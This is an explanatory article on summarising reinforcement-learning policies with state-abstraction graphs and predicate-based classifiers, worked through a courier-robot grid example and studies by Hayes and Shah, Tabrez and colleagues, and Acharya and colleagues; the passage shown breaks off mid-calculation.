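# Graph-Based and Classifier-Based Summaries of Reinforcement Learning Agents

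## Agents, states and what it means to summarise a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers use it to train programs that play games and control robots. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network that nobody can read. Since 2017, several research groups have tried to summarise policies by sorting the agent's situations into a few groups, each with a description. They then draw the agent's behaviour as a graph of those groups or state it as rules over yes-or-no tests. Most of the vocabulary for both kinds of summary comes from the theory of sequential decisions.

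### A delivery robot on a grid

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) gives it six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a discount factor that weighs later rewards against earlier ones, and a distribution over starting states. A state is a full description of the agent's situation at one time step. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

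In a simple example, a courier robot on a 4 × 4 grid starts at a depot in the bottom-left cell, (1,1), and has to bring a parcel to a customer's door in the top-right cell, (4,4). A state consists of the robot's column, its row and whether it has the parcel, which makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, plus a final one for "delivered". The robot can move up, down, left or right, pick up, or put down. Every action gives a reward of −1. The wheels slip, so a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. Picking up at the depot and putting down at the door always work; elsewhere those two actions change nothing. The discount factor is 1, so later rewards count in full.

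One good policy can be described in two sentences. If the agent doesn't have the parcel, it goes to the depot and picks it up. If it has the parcel, it goes right to column 4, then up to row 4, then puts the parcel down.

The value function gives the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy. A move that succeeds four times in five takes 1.25 attempts on average. From the depot, then, the robot needs one pick-up, six moves at 1.25 attempts each and one put-down, and the value is −9.5. The Bellman equation reaches the same numbers step by step, by tying the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

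V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × [R + γV(s′)]

Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In the cell just below the door, with the parcel on board, the equation gives V = −1 + 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × V, so V = −2.25.

A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as one delivery run. With 32 states, one could print the policy as a table, but this stops working when the states are camera images or continuous measurements. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) notes that large state spaces rule out exact storage, so most methods use an approximation, usually a neural network.

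### One decision or the whole policy

A local explanation accounts for one decision. If somebody asks why the robot moved right from cell (2,1), a good answer names the features of the state that mattered: the robot had the parcel, and the door was further to the right. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole.

The difference between explaining single actions and summarising a policy shows when the policy is faulty. A badly trained robot might reach the door, step left instead of putting the parcel down, step right again, and repeat this forever. Each of its moves across the grid is sensible and the local explanation of each would be true, so an observer finds the fault only by following where the actions lead. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) used this argument against the explanation methods of the time, most of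 which identified the input features behind a single choice. They argued that a supervisor deciding whether to trust an agent also needs to know what it will do afterwards. They list checking for loops as one use of a graph of the whole policy.

Such work is a small part of the field. Milani and colleagues call explanations of long-term behaviour "less-studied", and their table of representative publications has only three that extract clusters or abstract states. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers and adds a level between the single action and the policy, which is a particular sequence of interactions. It classes the graphs as surrogate models, meaning readable substitutes for an opaque policy. A graph can serve more than one level, because a person can read it from end to end or look up a single node to see what happens there.

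### Sorting states into groups

A state abstraction is a function that maps each state to one of a smaller number of groups, called abstract states. Abel gives the example of a wide hallway with its exit at the far end. The agent's position across the hallway does not affect the best action, so grouping the cells by distance from the exit reduces a grid of N × M cells to M abstract states.

Most groupings discard information that is less obviously useless, so they need a rule for which states may share a group. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) puts the existing rules into one framework with five criteria. The table lists them from strictest to loosest, and any grouping that satisfies one criterion also satisfies those below it. The right-hand columns give results summarised in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and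 Littman). In those columns, "planning" means computing the best policy from a known model, and Q-learning is a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience.

| Two states may share a group if they agree on | Planning on the groups | Q-learning on the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, and chance of moving to each group, for every action | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
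| Value of every action, under every policy | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
| Value of every action, under the best policy | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
| Best action and its value | Optimal policy | Values may not settle, but the policy is optimal |
| Best action only | Policy can be suboptimal | Policy can be suboptimal |

Some of these criteria group the courier grid's states differently. With the parcel on board, cells (3,1) and (2,2) are both four moves from the door, have value −6, and have right and up as their best moves, so the fourth criterion groups them together. The third separates them because a bad action, trying to move down, has a different total in each. From (3,1) it only bumps the robot against the edge, for a total of −7, while from (2,2) it usually takes the robot further away, for a total of −8. Grouping by the robot's own action alone is much coarser and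 joins all twelve parcel-carrying states in columns 1 to 3, since the robot goes right in each of them.

The last criterion can fail even though all states in a group share the same best action. An algorithm that keeps one value per action for each group has to average over states with different futures, and the average can put the wrong action first. Walsh and colleagues showed this in a grid world whose states have four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Grouping states by the values of all actions required the colour and both coordinates, grouping them by the best action and its value required only the coordinates, and grouping them by the best action alone required a single coordinate. Standard planning on that last grouping produced a suboptimal policy.

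Exact agreement is in any case rare. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, observe that exact criteria don't help when no two situations are quite alike, and they group similar states instead. If the action values inside a group differ by at most ε, then according to Abel's thesis the loss in value is at most 2ε × RMax / (1 − γ)², where RMax is the largest possible reward. But with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound allows a loss of 200 times the largest reward, while no policy could collect more than 100 times that reward. Similarity is also not transitive. A first state can resemble a second, and the second a third, when the first and third are too far apart to share a group. One solution in the thesis is to sort the values into bins of fixed width.

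### Groups for a learner and groups for a reader

All of this theory is meant to help the agent. Abel's three criteria for an abstraction are that it keeps near-optimal behaviour representable, that an algorithm can construct it efficiently, and that it reduces the time needed for learning or planning. None of them requires the groups to make sense to a person.

When the goal is explanation, the policy already exists, so nobody needs to recover a good one from the groups. Topin and Veloso distinguish their abstraction from those used for learning, which are usually built before or during training and produce a smaller decision process in which the agent still chooses between actions. Theirs is built after training, when the policy already determines how the agent acts, so it produces a Markov chain, a set of groups of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one group to the next.

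This changes which criteria are attractive. Grouping states by action alone is risky for a learner, but it guarantees that each group has one action to report to a reader, although it leaves what comes next vague. Four of the criteria in the table refer to the best policy or to all policies, whereas a summary of a faulty agent has to group states by what that agent does. The groups also need descriptions that a person can understand. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, accept a description that omits much of the original state if it is enough to interpret the agent's behaviour.

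### Predicates

The most direct way to get groups of states with descriptions is to define them with predicates. A predicate is a binary classifier with a verbal meaning, such as "the robot has the parcel", that is true or false of any state. A list of n predicates gives each state a string of n true-or-false values. States with the same string form a group, so there are at most 2ⁿ groups.

There are often fewer groups than this maximum, because some combinations of predicates are impossible. Three predicates for the courier might be "has the parcel", "is in the door's column" and "is at the door". They allow eight strings, but a robot at the door is always in the door's column, which rules out two. The maximum still rises fast, to 1,024 groups with ten predicates and more than a billion with thirty. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that adding predicates describes each state in more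 detail but also spreads the recorded data over more groups, until many groups have too few observations to support any probability. The problem is worse because the situations that most need explaining tend to be rare. A partial remedy is to measure the distance between two groups by the number of predicates on which they differ, and to use a well-observed group in place of a poorly observed one nearby.

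A program can also find groups without being given any words for them, and then somebody has to work out what the groups mean. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method by Koul and colleagues that turns a recurrent neural network, a network with a memory, into a finite state machine. The machine shows some structure, such as cycles in the behaviour, but its states are hard to interpret.

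### From recorded transitions to a graph

A policy graph is a directed graph whose nodes are abstract states and whose edges carry the agent's actions and transition probabilities. Building one requires only a record of what the agent did. Two predicates, "has the parcel" and "is in the door's column", are enough for a first policy graph of the courier. The abstract state is Fetch when neither predicate holds, Cross when the courier has the parcel but is outside the column, and Climb when both hold. Here is one delivery run, with two slips.

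| Step | State | Action | Next state | Group → next group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1), no parcel | pick up | (1,1), parcel | Fetch → Cross |
| 2 | (1,1), parcel | right | (2,1), parcel | Cross → Cross |
| 3 | (2,1), parcel | right | (2,1), parcel (slip) | Cross → Cross |
| 4 | (2,1), parcel | right | (3,1), parcel | Cross → Cross |
| 5 | (3,1), parcel | right | (4,1), parcel | Cross → Climb |
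| 6 | (4,1), parcel | up | (4,2), parcel | Climb → Climb |
| 7 | (4,2), parcel | up | (4,3), parcel | Climb → Climb |
| 8 | (4,3), parcel | up | (4,3), parcel (slip) | Climb → Climb |
| 9 | (4,3), parcel | up | (4,4), parcel | Climb → Climb |
| 10 | (4,4), parcel | put down | delivered | Climb → Delivered |

The probability on an edge is the number of times the agent took the edge's action in the starting group and was next in the group the edge points to, divided by the number of transitions that start in the starting group. This is P(s′, a | s), the joint probability of the action and the next group given the current one (Gimenez-Abalos et al.). Four transitions start in Cross. In three of them the robot went right and remained in Cross, and in one it went right and entered Climb, so the two edges have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. Five start in Climb, which gives 4/5 for "up, remain in Climb"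 and 1/5 for "put down, Delivered". Fetch has a single edge with probability 1, based on one observation. The finished graph has four nodes and five edges in place of 33 states.

### The Markov assumption

To predict more than one step ahead, a reader multiplies probabilities along a path through the graph. This assumes that the next group depends only on the current group, which Topin and Veloso call a "simplifying Markov assumption" and accept causes error. The original grid is Markov by construction, but grouping its states can remove that property.

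In Cross, for example, the graph gives a probability of 1/4 of entering Climb at every step, but in the grid the chance is zero from columns 1 and 2 and 80% from column 3. Right after the pick-up, the graph puts the chance of reaching Climb within two steps at 7/16, or 44%. The true chance is zero, because getting there takes at least three successful moves. Over longer stretches the error partly cancels out, so the average crossing takes 4 steps in the graph and 3.75 in the grid. More data would not fix the problem, because after thousands of runs the estimate would settle near 0.27 and be just as wrong about any particular column.

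A grouping is harmless exactly when it is lumpable, meaning that all states in a group have the same probabilities of moving to each of the other groups. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) traces this condition to Kemeny and Snell in 1960. Splitting groups further can always satisfy it, but leaves more groups. Here, replacing Cross with three groups, one for each column, would be enough.

A second consequence is that a policy graph depends on the conditions in which the agent was recorded. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the transition probabilities between groups can depend on the agent's policy, since they average over the states inside a group and the policy affects how often each state occurs. Even with the same grid and policy, starting the courier in column 3 with the parcel already on board raises the probability of the edge from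 Cross to Climb from about 0.27 to 0.8.

### Entropy

One can put a number on how much a node leaves open. Entropy measures the uncertainty of an outcome in bits. It is zero when the outcome is certain and one bit for a fair coin. For a node whose edges have probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

This gives 0.81 bits for Cross and 0.72 for Climb. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues split the entropy into a part for the action and a part for its outcome. In Cross the robot always goes right, so all the uncertainty is about where it ends up. In Climb the action determines the next group, so the uncertainty is about whether the robot will go up or put the parcel down. Uncertainty about the action is a bigger problem for an explanation, because a surrogate agent, which picks its actions from the graph, would try to put the parcel down in the wrong cell at one step in five.

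Adding the predicate "is at the door" splits Climb in two and removes the uncertainty about the action. Weighted by how often each node occurs in the ten transitions, the action entropy of the graph falls from 0.36 bits to zero. The world entropy rises from 0.32 to 0.65 because predicting the next node now requires predicting when the robot will reach the door. The total falls only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, with fewer groups making the next group easier to predict but the next action harder.

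Low entropy is not a reliable sign of a good summary either. One counterexample is an agent at a traffic light, which earns a reward for going up on green and a penalty for going up on red. On red, the agent picks at random among the three other directions, which is good behaviour but contributes 1.58 bits of action entropy. Green is the only state where the agent can earn a reward, but because the light is green only about 5% of the time, an error in the summary there would hardly affect the average entropy.

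Classifiers can be combined with a graph by using predicates to define its nodes, as in the courier example, or to name nodes that a clustering program has already formed. Classifiers can also replace the graph, when rules over them describe directly what the agent does and when.

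## Answering questions about a robot with yes-or-no classifiers: Hayes and Shah, 2017

The earliest of these methods answers questions in sentences. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) wanted people who work beside a robot to be able to ask when it performs some action, or why it has just failed to do so. They argue that access to the control code isn't enough. If statistical methods produced the policy, a reader may learn nothing useful about the robot's behaviour from the code, and a worker who cares about one behaviour has no efficient way to find the relevant part.

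### From a log to a set of states

The system builds its model of the robot from a log. A programmer marks the relevant variables, which give the state, and the relevant functions, which give the actions. The system records both while the robot runs, then turns the log into a graph with observed states as nodes and actions as the edges between them. The method does not depend on how the robot chooses its actions. Hayes and Shah applied it to hand-written conditional logic, reinforcement learning that stores its values in a table, and deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network.

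To find out when the robot performs an action, the system labels the states in which the robot took that action in the log as targets and the others as non-targets. The raw variable values of these states would not help a worker much, so Hayes and Shah have someone write a list of "communicable predicates", with phrases to use in the answers, such as "I am in the door's column".

### Shortening the formula

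The system evaluates every predicate on every target and non-target state, which gives each state a string of yes-or-no values. It joins the values in each target state's string with "and", then joins these strings with "or" to make one logical formula. The formula is correct but far too long to say aloud, so the system shortens it with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a procedure from the 1950s for simplifying logical expressions.

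Hayes and Shah illustrate this with two predicates, C1 and C2. Suppose the target states give the formula

(C1 and not C2) or (not C1 and not C2)

The two halves differ only in C1, so the formula is true whenever C2 is false and reduces to "not C2". Quine-McCluskey repeats this kind of merger until no two terms can be combined, then picks the smallest set of remaining terms that covers all the targets. The last step puts the phrases into a sentence template, such as "I do this when …".

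The delivery run from the previous section, with three predicates, gives four different strings.

| States in the log | Has the parcel | In the door's column | At the door | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, before the pick-up | no | no | no | pick up |
| Columns 1 to 3 | yes | no | no | right |
| Column 4, below the door | yes | yes | no | up |
| Column 4, at the door | yes | yes | yes | put down |

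If somebody asks "When do you go up?", the third row is the target, and the full formula is "I have the parcel, I am in the door's column and I am not at the door". Two of the six possible strings are missing from the log because the courier was never in column 4 without a parcel on this run. A common option in Quine-McCluskey is to treat each unseen string as a match or a non-match, whichever gives the shorter formula. With that option, the parcel condition drops out, and the answer becomes "I go up when I am in the door's column and not at the door".

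This sentence is true of every state in the log but false of the policy, because a courier without a parcel heads for the depot from any position. Checking the sentence against the same log would not expose the mistake, but checking it against a longer log that included a courier starting in column 4 would.

### Three kinds of question

The system accepts three forms of question: "When do you …?", "Why didn't you …?" and "What will you do when …?" The example above uses the first form.

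A "Why didn't you …?" question is about an action that somebody expected in a particular state. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022), which adapts the method to teams of robots, answers it by making that state the only target and using the states in which the robots perform the action as non-targets. The shortest formula then contains only what distinguishes the target from the non-targets. Suppose the courier goes right from cell (3,1) and the customer asks why it didn't go up. The string for that cell is yes-no-no, while the string for going up is yes-yes-no, so the answer is "because I am not in the door's column".

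A worker could find some faults this way. Suppose the courier's position sensor sticks at column 3. The robot reaches column 4 and keeps trying to drive right into the edge of the grid. When the worker asks why it didn't go up, it gives the same answer as before, but the worker can see that it is in the door's column. The contradiction suggests that the sensor is at fault. The method is less useful when the expected action never appears in the log, because there are no states to compare with. A badly trained courier that steps left and right at the door forever has never put a parcel down, so asking "Why didn't you put it down?" wouldn't help. Asking "What will you do when you are at the door?" would reveal the problem.

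That last form of question doesn't need Quine-McCluskey, because the system only has to find the states that fit the condition and look up what the robot did there. In the logged run, the courier tried to go up from three cells in the door's column, trying twice in one of them because of a slip, and then put the parcel down in the fourth. The most direct version of the method lists both actions in its answer. Boggess and colleagues report only the most frequent relevant action, which shortens the answer but would omit the courier's delivery.

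The answers also describe the robot's usual behavior, although a question like "Why didn't you …?" sounds as if it is about one event. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that the answers in the multi-robot version look like typical local explanations but are about likely paths, not a particular execution. A worker who asks why the robot stopped a minute ago learns how that moment differs from the moments when it usually carries on. This comparison is often what the worker wants to know, but it doesn't trace what happened inside the controller.

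### Overstatement and understatement

A finished description is itself a classifier of states, so it can overstate, covering states in which the robot does something else (a false positive), or understate, leaving out states in which the robot performs the action (a false negative). The courier's short answer about going up is an overstatement.

Some errors are unavoidable with the available predicates. Without "at the door", the cell at the door has the same string as the three below it, and no formula can separate them. If the description of when the courier goes up includes that string, it wrongly covers the cell at the door. If it excludes the string, it covers no cells at all. Strict predicate rules failed in the same way on mixed groups of states during the design of CAPS, a policy-graph method from 2022.

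Which error is worse depends on why the person is asking. Someone who asks when a robot arm swings, to stay out of its way, can tolerate an overstated answer but could be hurt if the answer is understated. For a quality manager who asks when the robot inspects parts, overstatement is worse because it would hide the parts the robot skips. Quine-McCluskey looks for a formula that fits the targets exactly and has no setting for preferring one error to the other.

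### The three case studies

Hayes and Shah tried the system on three tasks. One was delivery on a grid, with nine predicates and a log of 250 actions. Nine predicates allow 512 strings, so more than half of them can't have appeared in the log. Many of the missing strings were presumably impossible, but the log contained no evidence for describing the rest.

The second task was CartPole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The controller was a neural network, and Hayes and Shah wrote ten predicates for it. This is a harder case than the grid because the state consists of four continuous numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed. A predicate such as "the pole is leaning right" records only whether one of these numbers is above or below a fixed threshold. A pole that leans slightly to the right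 may need a push to the right if it is still falling, but a push to the left if it is swinging back fast. Predicates for the direction of swing help, but they omit its speed, which can affect which push is correct. Milestone classifiers, from 2020, learn their conditions from data instead of fixing them in advance.

Hayes and Shah compare the generated CartPole description with one from an expert. This is a sensible check on whether the output resembles what a knowledgeable person would say. It is a weaker check on accuracy, because an expert knows how to balance a pole but not necessarily how this network does it. Where the two descriptions disagree, the generated one could describe the network better. A more direct test of accuracy is to count how often a description predicts the network's next push, a measure that later work calls fidelity.

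In the third task a robot inspected parts, and Hayes and Shah injected a fault to show how questions could help somebody find it. Their abstract's claim that the system helps with "fault diagnosis by non-experts" is based on this demonstration, but they ran no study with human participants. The demonstration shows that the answers contained the relevant information for one fault, chosen by people who knew what it was. It doesn't show whether a factory worker would have asked the right question or understood the reply. Iucci (2021) later applied the method to a reinforcement learning module that reduces risks when robots and people work together.

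### Short formulas with irrelevant conditions

Later work on teams of robots revealed a problem that is easy to miss in small examples. Boggess and colleagues used a search-and-rescue task in which a flying robot and one of two ground robots must work together to rescue the victim. When they applied the 2017 method directly and asked when the flying robot rescues the victim, the answer was that it does so when it detects the victim and the first ground robot doesn't detect the fire or doesn't detect the obstacle.

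The fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue. They are in the answer because they happened to separate the target states from the others in the log, and Quine-McCluskey searches for short formulas regardless of what causes what. The answer also omits that a ground robot has to help. Boggess and colleagues solved this by filtering the input. They used knowledge of the task to keep only the robots, predicates and joint actions relevant to the question, and the answers then identified which robots had to detect the victim together.

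Boggess and colleagues tested both versions on 116 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each participant read answers of both kinds and used them to predict what the robots would do. Participants averaged 5.2 correct predictions out of 6 with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the direct adaptation. In the published sample questions, the "when" and "why not" items are yes-or-no questions and the "what" item offers five actions. If the other questions had the same format, guessing would have scored about 2.4, so the direct adaptation seems to have given people no help with these questions. Part of the reason is that the task depends on cooperation, which a method for single robots was never designed to describe. The result is therefore weak evidence about how useful the answers are for one robot.

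A minimal formula can also be very long. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) again used the 2017 method as a baseline, applying it to each robot separately and merging the answers. For a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the merged answer to a "when" question contained 267 conditions. Their own method, which also uses Quine-McCluskey, reduced this to 153. The reduction was proportionally much greater in search and rescue with nine robots, from 54 conditions to 11.

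The 2025 method also handles uncertainty in a new way. Each robot acts on its own observations, and the logs don't always show whether one robot finished its task before another began. If the order is unknown, the method uses "may" to describe a task that might have to come first. In the warehouse, all 153 conditions were of this kind. In a study, 21 participants predicted the robots' behaviour better with these answers than with the baseline, for all three forms of question.

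### The cost of an exact answer

The main technical complaint about the 2017 method is that it is slow. In the worst case, the work in Quine-McCluskey grows in proportion to 3ⁿ / ln n, where n is the number of predicates. That expression is about 26,000 for ten predicates and more than a billion for twenty. The problem is worse for teams because each robot adds its own copy of every predicate. In the search-and-rescue task, the direct adaptation took 72 milliseconds to answer a "when" question about three robots. With four robots, it had not finished after an hour, whereas the filtered version took 31 milliseconds.

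Hayes later returned to the problem with two colleagues. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, describe an algorithm called SPEAR, which coaches a person who has a wrong picture of a task. Their main example is an evacuation in which the person doesn't know where the fires are. SPEAR works out which dangerous states the person is likely to run into and then has to describe them in words, which is the same covering problem that Hayes and Shah had. Instead of Quine-McCluskey it uses an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

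minimise Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + L Σₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼxⱼ

subject to Σⱼ uᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ 1 for every target state i

Here xⱼ is 1 if the description uses predicate j and 0 if it doesn't, and cⱼ is the penalty for using it, such as the length of its phrase. The value uᵢⱼ is 1 if predicate j is true of target state i, so the constraint requires the description to cover every target. The value vₖⱼ is 1 if predicate j is true of state k on the route the person should take. L is a large penalty for wrongly including such states.

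The program therefore rules out understatement but allows overstatement, which it does not penalize away from the desired route. Suppose the central hallway has two fires and no predicate picks out exactly those two spots. Quine-McCluskey fails because it requires an exact cover. SPEAR can produce "the center hallway is on fire", which is false of most of the hallway but sends the person along a safe route.

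The same program can describe a policy if the non-target states take the place of the route. Suppose the courier has only the predicates "has the parcel" and "in the door's column", each of which adds 1 to the total, and L is 100. The targets are the three states in which the courier goes up. "Has the parcel" covers all three but also four non-targets from the log, so its total is 401. "In the door's column" covers all three and only one non-target, the door itself, so its total is 101. Combining the two predicates adds 2 and still covers the door, which gives 102. The program therefore picks "in the door's column", which is imperfect, but Quine-McCluskey would have found no exact answer.

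Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025), in *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching*, report that SPEAR needs less than 50 seconds to choose from nearly 10,000 predicates, and that its running time grows linearly with their number. They report that the older method takes 60 to 120 seconds for ten predicates on similar hardware. But running time clearly depends on more than the number of predicates, since the 72-millisecond answer about three robots involved 18 predicates, six for each robot. The comparison also depends on how predicates are counted, because the integer program can only choose from a prepared list, where every combination such as "in the central hallway and carrying an extinguisher" needs its own entry. Thirteen basic predicates already have 8,191 combinations, so unless somebody limits them, the list and the running time can grow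 exponentially with the number of basic predicates.

The speed-up is still large enough to matter in practice, and much of it comes from giving up exactness. Tabrez and colleagues asked 12 graduate researchers in AI and robotics about this trade-off. For each of five tasks, the participants ranked three messages: raw coordinates, an exact description, such as that it is bad to put the red cereal and the purple cereal in the trash, and a looser version that just said "cereals". They generally ranked the loose version highest, and nine of the twelve chose it for any further tasks. In the two simplest tasks, they tended to rank the exact description below the coordinates.

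People in the first study had already seen the right behaviour and gave their opinions about which message would be most helpful. A second study measured what 38 online participants learned. Half received loose descriptions of good and bad states, and half received step-by-step instructions. Both groups chose the right action in most of the five tasks, averaging 4.3 and 4.7 respectively. But those given descriptions understood the hidden facts of the situation in an average of 4.1 tasks, compared with 1.8 for those given instructions.

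This is encouraging for descriptions of states in general, but the messages described the task, not a robot's policy. In coaching, an overstatement is harmless if the person still takes the right route, but it can mislead someone who wants to predict a robot. For example, a customer who believes the courier goes up whenever it is in column 4 will be wrong each time it is there without a parcel.

### Writing the predicates

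A faster solver doesn't help if the list of predicates lacks the right one. People write the predicates by hand for each task, and the answers can mention only what those predicates cover. If a robot stops whenever the light is poor and nobody has written a predicate about light, the system will explain the stops with whichever other predicates happen to fit. The programmer has to anticipate the causes of behaviour that nobody yet understands, which is hardest for the faults the method is supposed to reveal.

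Tabrez (2024) acknowledges in *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming* that current methods need extensive hand engineering and are sensitive to changes in the environment. The 2025 work on SPEAR still depends on predicates defined in advance, and suggests that large language models could generate them.

Quine-McCluskey always produces a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made of conditions joined by "and", but the same logical content can be written in other forms. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, studied how easily people can interpret such forms, using explanations from agents in highway driving, emergency triage and a game called chopsticks.

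## Milestone classifiers and decision trees: Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2020

It is often more useful to know whether a robot will collect another parcel or head for the door than to know when it takes a single action, such as going up. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020), in *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, summarised an agent at this larger scale by marking events in recorded trajectories and training a decision tree to predict which event comes next. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction, so a person can read the conditions for each prediction off its branches.

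### Building features by combination

Acharya and colleagues objected that Hayes and Shah's system explains policies in terms of actions and relies on predicates that someone fixed beforehand. They argued that this prevents it from scaling to complex tasks. In their method, a program generates the candidate conditions, which they call experiential features. It starts with the positions of the things in the environment, calculates the distances between them, and then compares those distances. One resulting feature is whether the agent is further from the goal than its adversary is.

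The test environment contained the agent, an adversary, a goal and three fuel pods. Their six positions give 12 coordinates, 15 distances between pairs and 105 ways to compare two of those distances. These add up to 132, the number of features that Acharya and colleagues report. The features identify the pods by role, such as the fuel closest to the agent, closest to the goal or furthest from the adversary, so a condition from one map can apply to another map with the pods in different places.

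With twelve things on the map, the same method would produce 2,235 features, which is easy for a program but too many to write by hand. Training the tree also sets the thresholds for numerical features, which hand-written predicates fix in advance. But people still have to decide which things and relationships to measure, so the features can miss a cause, as hand-written predicates can. The claim that the method scales is plausible, but a small grid is weak evidence for it.

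### A short trajectory, step by step

Suppose an agent starts in cell (1,1) of a small grid. Pod A is in (1,3), pod B is in (4,1) and the goal is in (4,3). The agent drives right to pod B and then up to the goal, without collecting pod A.

First, the program computes the features at every time step. Here they are distances, counted in moves.

Second, it runs the milestone classifiers. Each one takes two consecutive states and returns 1 if its event has just happened and 0 otherwise. An expert writes these classifiers. One might test whether the agent's position now equals the goal's. The reward function is a good source of milestones because it lists events that matter.

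Third, the program labels each time step with the next milestone. Acharya and colleagues call this label a strategy. If the next milestone is a fuel pod, the label also includes the pod's current role. If the pod has two roles, this example uses "closest to agent".

| Time | Position | Moves to A | Moves to B | Moves to goal | Milestone reached | Strategy label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | 2 | 3 | 5 | none | fuel closest to goal |
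| 2 | (2,1) | 3 | 2 | 4 | none | fuel closest to agent |
| 3 | (3,1) | 4 | 1 | 3 | none | fuel closest to agent |
| 4 | (4,1) | 5 | collected | 2 | fuel | goal |
| 5 | (4,2) | 4 | collected | 1 | none | goal |
| 6 | (4,3) | 3 | collected | 0 | goal | (end) |

The label changes at time 2 although the agent is on its way to pod B throughout, because B has become the nearer pod.

Fourth, the program trains the tree. At each branch it picks the test that most reduces the Gini impurity, which is the chance that two random draws from a group have different labels:

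G = 1 − Σ p²

Here p is the share of each label in the group. The five labelled steps contain one "fuel closest to goal", two "fuel closest to agent" and two "goal", so G = 0.64. A good first test is whether the agent is nearer to the goal than to the fuel closest to the goal. This is true only at times 4 and 5, both labelled "goal", and it lowers the average impurity to 0.27. The second test is whether the agent is further from the fuel closest to the goal than from the fuel closest to itself. It separates time 1 from times 2 and 3, which lowers the impurity to zero. The second test partly restates the labelling rule, which uses the same distances.

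The first test could have been "the agent is in column 4" and worked just as well. A single trajectory doesn't contain enough information to separate a real condition from a coincidence, which is also why the answer about rescuing a victim included the fire and the obstacle. Training on many different maps helps because column 4 then has no fixed relation to the goal.

### The experiment

Acharya and colleagues used an 8 × 8 grid and placed everything on it at random in each episode. The adversary chases the agent, with some randomness in its moves. An episode succeeds if the agent reaches the goal without being caught. Collecting fuel pods is optional but earns a reward, and the reward for reaching the goal rises once the agent has all three.

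The agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the next positions of the agent and the adversary from their current positions and the agent's action. At every step, a planner uses this model to simulate sequences of actions and ranks them by reward. The agent then takes the first action of the highest-ranked sequence.

One tree predicts from the starting positions whether an episode will succeed. A second tree predicts which of seven strategy labels applies at each time step: goal, caught, unterminated, fuel closest to the agent, fuel closest to the goal, fuel furthest from the adversary, or any other fuel. The strategy tree from real data predicts that the agent goes straight to the goal when the goal is nearer to the agent than any fuel is. This condition is also the first test in the invented example.

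Acharya and colleagues left failed episodes out of the data for the strategy tree. A successful episode can't end in capture or run out of time, so two of the seven labels should never occur in that data. The tree therefore describes what the agent does in successful episodes and omits the moves that lead to a capture, which a supervisor would probably most want to understand.

They also trained both trees on imagined trajectories, which the world model generates without using the real environment. The program picks a random starting state, lets the planner choose an action, draws the next state from the model's predicted probabilities, and repeats the last two steps until the imagined episode ends. They then tested all four trees on the same data from the real environment.

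| Tree | Accuracy, trained on real data | Balanced accuracy, trained on real data | Accuracy, trained on imagined data | Balanced accuracy, trained on imagined data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome tree | 86.92% | 65.86% | 85.91% | 63.07% |
| Strategy tree | 78.36% | 43.62% | 75.52% | 37.76% |

### Common and rare behaviours

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. The documentation of the software library scikit-learn, *sklearn.metrics.balanced accuracy score*, defines balanced accuracy as the average of the recall on each class. Recall is the share of a class's cases that the classifier gets right. If 80 of 100 time steps have the label "goal" and the rest have two other labels, a tree that always predicts "goal" is 80% accurate. Its recalls are 100%, 0% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is only 33%.

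For the outcome tree, the two reported figures are enough to work out roughly how it did on the rarer outcome. Let q be the share of episodes with the more common outcome, and let r₁ and r₂ be the recalls on the common and the rare outcome:

(r₁ + r₂) / 2 = 0.6586

q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₂ = 0.8692

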